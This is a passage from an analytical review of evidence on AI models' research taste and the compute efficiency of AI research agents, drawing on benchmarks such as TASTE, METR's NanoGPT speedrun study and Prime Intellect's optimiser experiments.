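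Companies with less compute may not have the most skilled researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and richer companies often hire from their rivals. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes that companies with less compute probably don't innovate faster, and that innovation, copying and distillation together probably can't close a tenfold gap.

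This is some evidence against the most optimistic reading of the surveys, but it can't show what would happen if a company with less compute also had the best researchers. Counting original ideas instead of comparing finished models would avoid the problem of distillation. DeepSeek might do well by that measure, since its reported experiments on latent attention took so little compute. But companies with more compute keep many of their best ideas secret, so outsiders can't count those ideas or know how much compute they took.

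## Can AI systems tell which experiment will work before it is run?

A company can hire only so many star researchers, but it could run many copies of an AI system with their judgement. Researchers have tried to measure that judgement in three ways. Some ask a model to predict the result of a completed experiment. These questions have definite answers, but the model's training data may have included them. Others ask which of two proposals experts would prefer. This works for untried ideas, but the experts may be wrong. A few show a model an unfinished project and ask what to do next. This is closest to real research, but usually nobody learns what would have happened if the project had taken a different next step.

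### Predicting published results

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two competing ideas had done better on more of a paper's benchmarks. The pairs of ideas came from conference papers, and one pair might be two methods for getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The training set had 6,000 older pairs, and the test set had 1,585 newer pairs that people had checked against the original papers.

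Wen and colleagues took several precautions against leaked answers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the training data cut-off of their main model, GPT-4.1. The descriptions left out results and dates, and the system's search tool returned only papers from before the cut-off.

GPT-4.1 picked the winner about 51% of the time, even with the search tool. After training on the older pairs, it reached 77%. The same training raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, a weaker model, only from 45% to 54%, so the pairs probably don't contain a shortcut that is easy to learn.

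The scoring makes untrained models look worse than they are. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked the pair wrong if the answer changed. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) note in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that random guessing scores 25% under this rule. A laboratory could toss a coin whenever the two answers conflict. If GPT-4.1's answers conflicted on a fifth of the pairs, the coin tosses would raise its accuracy from 51% to 61%.

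For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 of the harder pairs, all about language models, with five voting on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The system's seven-pair lead could be partly luck. But the researchers found the task hard, since counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic, picked after the results were known, would have raised their accuracy to only 60%.

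The test best protected against leaks used 33 pairs from projects that had never appeared online. The system was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system beats chance.

Researchers also seldom publish a new method that loses to an old one, so a model could score well on published pairs just by favouring newer ideas. Wen and colleagues, however, found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts, such as favouring specialised ideas. Accuracy averaged 81% where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% where it pointed to the loser, so the system relied only partly on such features.

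Mule and colleagues got similar results with a much smaller model. They trained it on pairs of methods from public leaderboards for language tasks, and it picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5. On recent results from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, their best version scored 49% and GPT-5 46%. Both scores were well above the 25% expected from random guessing, but much of the advantage from training had disappeared.

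### Predicting small experiments

The newest models are better at predicting which experiments will work, even without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose changes to working programs for eight public data-science contests, then ran every change. Five models predicted each new score from the program, its current score and the code for the change.

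Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the five models. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 changes, and its R² was 0.49, so its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the real results. GPT-6 Astra got the direction right 76% of the time and Kimi K3 69%. All five underestimated large effects. Opus 5.5 also made some large errors. On a dog-breed identification task, it predicted that one change would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

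These figures probably overstate how well the models would do in a laboratory. To get a wide range of outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. Someone who could tell only which changes were meant to do harm could correctly predict whether the score would rise or fall up to about 74% of the time. The changes a laboratory considers are all meant to help, so they are harder to tell apart. The contests are also old and public, so the models may have read about what worked in them.

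Any such test needs a simple method for comparison, because some results are easy to guess. *MLE-World* (2026), for example, found that statistics about a task predict many of the scores that programs get on it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the earlier experiments from a project and asked them to predict the next score, using 1,173 experiments from 120 projects. They compared the models with a simple rule, which predicts that the next experiment will score the same as the last. On their scale, the rule had an error of 0.61, while random variation between runs would leave a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of this gap. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it around 2030.

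### Predicting what experts prefer

Many research proposals can't be checked against a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

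At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. The reasons that emerged in discussion included different expectations about what would work (23% of cases), different weights on importance, novelty and ease (21%), and one researcher misreading the proposal (17%). Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

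Claude Fable 5 matched the chosen answer on 60% of pairs, and nearly all the other models scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each score has an error of about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Fable 5 was less accurate when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. On same-question pairs, models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. A laboratory could therefore get better judgements from the same model by changing the information it provides.

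### Agreeing with experts and being right

Nobody ran the proposals in *TASTE*, so a high score would show only that a model shares the researchers' opinions. If researchers picked the better of two ideas 60% of the time, a model that always agreed with them would score 100% on agreement but be right only 60% of the time. A model that was right 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, would agree with them on only 56% of pairs, so the test would rank it far below the first model even though it was more accurate.

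Experts can agree with each other and still predict poorly. In Wen and colleagues' study, each expert agreed with the majority of their group of five 75% of the time on average, but the majority's predictions were no more accurate than a coin toss. Five people guessing at random would each agree with their group's majority 69% of the time. Experts may judge safety proposals better than they predict benchmark results, but agreement alone can't show that they do.

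Researchers can judge models' predictions against citations instead of recruiting human judges. TastyBench, a 2025 test that Baig and colleagues cite, compared models' rankings of reinforcement learning papers, based on the papers' core ideas, with how quickly each paper gathered citations. The models did badly. But citations also depend on fashion, the laboratory's fame and how easily others can reuse the method. The test also excluded papers with few citations, so it didn't test whether models recognise ideas that nobody takes up.

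*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with what researchers in four areas published next. The agents matched far fewer of the published ideas than human researchers did, and running up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap. This is evidence that agents explore different ideas from people, but it doesn't show that their ideas are worse, since a good idea that nobody else has thought of would also fail to match.

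### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports a test based on sessions in which the company's researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic looked for moments when the researcher had followed a direction that turned out to be a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

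In 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time.

The researcher had made a poor choice in every case, which gave the models a large advantage. Even if two researchers are equally good, either will look better in a sample of the other's mistakes. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

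Together, these results give a rough idea of what would happen without the selection. If a share d of all decisions are detours, the model should win about

0.64·d + 0.20·(1 − d)

of the time. If one decision in ten is a detour, that is 24%. The model would win more than half only if over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. This assumes that the 20% figure holds for Mythos Preview and that the remaining decisions resemble the strong ones, some of which were probably only average.

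The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number, because both models were tested on the same moments. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to imagine where they would have led. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) asks models to choose between two plausible directions for a project. It avoids this problem because it uses the choices to describe the models' tastes and doesn't score them.

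Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's test as evidence that AI systems predict better than experts, in some situations, which next steps are worth taking. The description is fair, but a laboratory doesn't know beforehand which of its decisions will turn out to be detours.

### Why the scores differ so much

Fable 5 scored 60% on safety proposals, while the slightly newer Fable 5.1 predicted the direction of 78% of the changes in the data-science contests. The contest changes were small and precise, and the model could see the code and current score. A safety proposal describes months of work, and its value depends partly on what future AI systems will be like.

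The labels also differ in reliability. Two runs of the same program usually give similar scores, while other researchers would disagree with about 23% of the chosen answers in *TASTE*. Fable 5's score was a little over a third of the way from chance to human agreement.

Training on past results raised the model's score in Wen and colleagues' study from 51% to 77%. No comparable training set exists for safety proposals, because 92 pairs are too few to teach a model much. Contamination could also raise scores on old public results, but it can't explain everything, since in *IdeaTaste* models trained before the reference papers appeared matched more of the human ideas than later models that might have seen them.

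To remove these differences, the same models and experts would have to judge one set of untried ideas, and a laboratory would then run all of them, including those everyone expected to fail.

### What accuracy is worth in compute

Suppose that exactly one idea in each pair works and the laboratory can run only one of them. Choosing by coin toss yields 0.5 successes per run, and choosing with a judge of accuracy q yields q, so the judge multiplies successes by 2q. At 60% accuracy, the multiplier is 1.2, and the laboratory would need 17% fewer runs to get the same number of successes as before. At 77% accuracy, the multiplier is 1.54, and it would need 35% fewer. A perfect judge would only double the successes, because half of the ideas already work.

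A laboratory can gain more by ranking many ideas and running only the best. Suppose it has 100 ideas whose values follow a bell curve, and a success is an idea whose value is in the top tenth. If the judge's scores also follow a bell curve, its accuracy on pairs gives the correlation between score and value, by the same formula as for proxy runs. The last column shows how often the judge's top-ranked idea would be a success.

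| Accuracy on random pairs | Successes compared with a coin toss, one good idea per pair | Correlation | Success rate of the top-ranked idea out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 times | 0 | 10% |
| 60% | 1.2 times | 0.31 | 30% |
| 77% | 1.54 times | 0.75 | 79% |
| 100% | 2.0 times | 1 | almost 100% |

A judge who is right on only 60% of pairs can therefore triple the success rate. Bansal and colleagues use a similar calculation to estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest beats an average idea by 70% as much, on average, as the best idea does.

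The scores from *TASTE* can't go into this table without adjustment, because they measure agreement rather than success and come from pairs that researchers found easy to separate. The two ideas in a random pair would often be closer in value, so accuracy would be lower.

Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose ten judges, each right on 60% of pairs, score every idea, and the laboratory averages their scores. If their errors are independent, accuracy rises to 75%. If half of the variance in each judge's error is common to all of them, accuracy rises only to 63%, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 64%. Copies of one model would probably add little because they share the same blind spots. If every copy overrates complicated ideas, for example, the laboratory may use its whole budget on them.

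Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested whether ranking helps in practice. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, forecast whether each would succeed and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted every experiment. AI auditors judged the experiments' value, and the models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' top choices more often than random picks would have. But Kanke couldn't show that ranking worked better than taking the first experiment each model proposed. The models may already propose their best idea first, which would leave little for ranking to add.

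## What have research agents achieved per unit of experiment compute?

Besides picking promising experiments, an agent that does its own research has to write working code, tell a real gain from luck and know when to stop. The best public evidence of agents doing all this comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Keller Jordan introduced Muon. Each record is a version of the training code that brings a small language model to a target loss faster than the previous record.

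Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR traced where the ideas in the first 77 came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques a further 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Four of these records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent noticed that the compiled code was ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. But the teams behind the agents didn't disclose how much compute they used or how many attempts failed, so the records aren't enough to judge how efficient the agents were.

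### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR published a study in which it ran agents on the contest and counted the costs. It summarises each agent's ability as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. A later METR note defines it as

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

where s_A(x) is the agent's improvement after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the human's. On a graph of improvement against money, an agent's curve usually rises quickly and then flattens, while the human curve keeps climbing. The horizon is the point where they cross. With a smaller budget the agent is better value, and with a larger one the human is.

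Even when an agent beats a human at $1,000, ten such runs don't beat $10,000 of human work. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and once they have found those, spending more gains little.

To draw the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These took about 142 hours and together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1% speedup. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. The estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, which METR raised to 16 because the model had underestimated the six known cases. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500 per 1%.

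Six models then started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and chip time combined. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

Afterwards, METR reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. All the progress reported by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so those agents had only been following random variation between runs. Opus 4.8's final code was about 1.5% faster than the starting record, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected, for example, a change that froze part of the network once the loss was almost at the target.

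At METR's human rate, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of 4%. The horizons depend heavily on that rate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | Gain at that point | GPT-5.5's horizon | Gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

Between the last two rows, the human cost rises fourfold and the horizons rise by roughly as much, because the agents' curves are nearly flat by then. Between the first two rows, the human cost rises 2.5 times, but Opus 4.8's horizon rises 28 times. METR warns of this instability when the two curves have similar slopes, because a small tilt in one then moves the point where they cross a long way. The order of the two models also reverses. The $14,400 figure must come from extending Opus 4.8's curve, because no agent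 could spend that much.

Given the uncertainty in METR's correction to the language model's estimates, the human cost could be about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The true cost may well be higher, because METR leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. If his 18 records had the same average gain as the six in the interviews, including that time would add about 17 hours per 1% and double the cost. Agents would then look better than METR's main figures suggest, but they would still be far behind what people have achieved in total. METR estimates that all the human labour in the contest came to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

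### Experiment spending by people and agents

The human curve counts only labour, because the contributors' compute costs were small. One of the two contributors told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Together they set 25 records, and each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total. They did most of their testing on a single chip and used a full eight-chip machine only for final runs.

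METR's figures allow a rough estimate of compute per 1% gain, though METR doesn't calculate it. If the 25 records were as large on average as the six from the interviews, they add up to about 41%. METR's statement that the pair made 12% of the contest's cumulative speed-up gives almost the same total, if that share is measured in logarithms. For the agents, the table assumes that whole runs used the full $10,000 and that experiments took 70% to 90% of the cost throughout.

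| | Experiment compute per 1% gain | Human labour or model calls per 1% gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two contributors | $150–200 | about $2,100 |
| Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, up to the horizon | $1,750–2,250 | $250–750 |
| Opus 4.8, whole run | $4,700–6,000 | $700–2,000 |
| GPT-5.5, whole run | $7,000–9,000 | $1,000–3,000 |

Up to their horizons, the agents used roughly 10 times as much compute as the people for the same gain. Over whole runs they used about 25 to 60 times as much.

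Some of this gap comes from METR's set-up. The agents had constant access to 32 chips and little reason to use them sparingly, while the contributors were partly paying for theirs. One contributor ran most of his tests one at a time to limit the cost. METR calls its set-up inefficient and expects that a better one would cost much less. But a better set-up would hardly change the horizon. An agent that gains 1.5% in total can't have a horizon above 1.5 × $2,500 = $3,750, even if its experiments are free. Less waste would reduce the compute per 1% gain, but the agent would still run out of improvements it can find.

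The agents also started from a later record, number 78, after people and other agents had taken many of the easier gains. The six records from the interviews fall between numbers 34 and 58. The two contributors said remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but better tools and intuition had made up for it. METR likewise found that the labour behind a 1% gain stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The later start therefore probably explains only part of the gap, unless agents run out of ideas sooner than people do.

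Other omissions make the people look more efficient than they were. Three of the six records built on outside research, and their $150 to $200 doesn't include the compute used for that research. METR also interviewed people who had succeeded. Of the contest's 38 contributors, 10 produced 90% of the total speed-up, and nobody knows how much compute was used by people who tried but never set a record.

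Even so, the two groups worked very differently. One contributor spent about 20 hours examining the validation data and the model's internal behaviour before forming a hypothesis, which he then tuned in 3 to 5 hours on an H100. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its code, most of them new combinations of a few numerical settings. One of its best ideas, a faster way to load data, came from studying the timings in its existing training logs. It could have done more of this analysis without using more experiment compute.

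### The same chips with different models

METR's study doesn't separate the agents' skill from the size of their budget. A fairer test of skill gives several models the same starting code and chips. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for research agents, reports such a test from August 2026, with 153 runs and 18 models. The test used a version of the contest in which agents may change only the optimiser and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the best human entry took 2,600.

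The table shows selected results. After 24 hours of agent time, each run had used at most 192 chip-hours. If every step takes the same compute, the logarithm of the reduction in steps gives the compute saved.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Compute saved, log points | Best result | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 8.9 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 7.7 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
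| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 4.0 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3.4 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 1.7 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

With the same chip time, Fable 5 saved 2.6 times as much as Opus 4.8 and 5 times as much as GPT-5.5. Two runs of the same model typically finish the first day about 54 steps apart, so the order of Fable 5 and Opus 5 could be due to chance, but their lead over the older models is too large to be. The lead also holds when Prime Intellect compares the models after equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text, so the better models weren't just running more tests.

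Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the gap between models to how they tested those ideas. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after one run, or because of their own bugs. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned row normalisation, a useful change, after making errors in its scaling. Stronger models repeated borderline results three times and ran eight repeats only when their estimate of the noise justified it. Prime Intellect deliberately didn't tell the agents that rerunning a recipe with the same random seed still changes the loss slightly. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent discovered this and found that the variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds. It could then compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller differences with the same compute.

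After adopting a change, the best agents also checked whether earlier changes still helped and removed those that didn't. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that made things worse individually but helped together. One late retest of an old idea saved 31 steps.

Part of the lead may come from knowledge rather than skill. Newer models were trained on more papers, and perhaps on more of the contest's own records. When METR started agents from a record set in 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". Prime Intellect found nothing fundamentally new in any of its 153 runs. For most models, it kept the best of several attempts. It didn't test whether the gains hold in larger models or whether the new optimisers make each step slower.

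Returns fell quickly even for the best agent. In its best run, Fable 5 used about 22 chip-hours per log point on the first day and up to 150 after that.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that relied more on the number of runs. Agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, which took about 14,000 H200 chip-hours. They reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990. They could read the human entries as these appeared, and staff intervened about 100 times. When Prime Intellect required the agents to use only new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline.

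Three months later, Fable 5's best run got the step count down to 2,726 with at most 1,670 chip-hours, an eighth as much. Fable 5 may have known about the recipes that people and agents had published by then, so better experiments may not account for all of the saving. But the earlier agents had also wasted compute by adding components and rarely trying to remove any. One thorough round of removing and retuning components saved about 20 steps, a third of their final lead over the human record. All such rounds together took only about 5% of the runs.

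*NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the company Intology, found much less progress. The agents it tested, including Codex and Claude Code, recovered 9.3% of the improvement people had made and used most of their compute to tune numerical settings. Each agent had about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips, or roughly 520 chip-hours.

### Autoresearch and older algorithms

Karpathy's autoresearch used far less compute for a larger gain. Fortune (2026) reports that his agent ran 700 experiments in two days and kept 20 improvements. When he applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. Schmid reports in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the time to reach GPT-2's performance fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, and that the agent ran about 12 experiments an hour.

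That is a hit rate of 2.9% and a gain of about 0.6 log points per hit. If each experiment used one chip, the search took about 58 chip-hours, or 5 per log point. This is less than a quarter of what Fable 5 used on its first day, even though Karpathy's agent ran on a much older model. Its starting code probably left more room for improvement. Karpathy had tuned the code carefully, but he hadn't had dozens of rivals competing to improve it. Early gains in the speedrun also took less human labour. METR estimates that a 1% gain cost about $200 in the early records, when contributors could still borrow known techniques, and $2,500 later.

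Karpathy didn't run another search method for comparison. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* compared conventional algorithms with language models that edited the code. The best conventional algorithm stayed ahead of the language models, but the scores were close. Each method had 24 hours on one chip, enough for about 300 or more five-minute trials, and the researchers repeated each search three times.

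| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.991 |
| Random search over 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the code | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation, over 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, with advice from Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

TPE and Opus 4.6 were effectively tied, because TPE's lead was tiny compared with the spread between repeats (0.0019 for TPE and 0.0027 for Opus 4.6). They tied even though TPE runs on an ordinary processor and takes almost no computation. The comparison leaves out the language models' own compute, which would count against them in a laboratory where agents and experiments share chips. However, TPE could search only settings that already existed in Karpathy's code, within ranges that people had chosen.

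Results from the two agents that edited the code also suggest that a better model gets more from the same chips. Opus 4.6 lowered the score by 0.0140 and Qwen3.5-27B by 0.0096, about a third less. But Qwen3.5-27B's results varied by 0.0046 between repeats, so three repeats are too few to establish the size of the difference.

### Anthropic's training-code task

The most dramatic figures come from Anthropic, which asks Claude models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The best speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026.

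These are final scores, not gains per experiment. They don't show whether the two models used the same number of trial runs, so experiment compute may not have been held fixed. Prime Intellect notes that the task runs on a machine with ordinary processors, so it needs little specialised hardware.

A program that an agent can speed up 52 times must also have had a lot of room for improvement. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model that achieved that speedup, yet it made METR's contest code only 1.5% faster. Anthropic's result is good evidence that agents have become much better at optimising code, but a laboratory whose training code is already close to the best known should expect gains more like those in METR's study.

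### Budgets in open-ended research

In all of these tasks, the agent gets a score after every run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate allowance for chips. The agents, which used Opus 4.8, did the engineering for hundreds of experiments without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

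Unlike METR's agents, which ran too many experiments on small refinements, these agents ran too few on their best ideas before giving up on them. One of the two planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, based on small tests with hand-picked or artificial data. If an agent starts with its best idea but tests it only once, with only 20% power, it will usually drop the idea and pursue a worse one.

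Neither agent was short of resources. One spent just over a third of its model-call budget and the other about 40%, although both could see how much was left and had been told to use it. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their evidence was weak, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software, with the same time limit and model-call budget, and saw nearly all the same failures.
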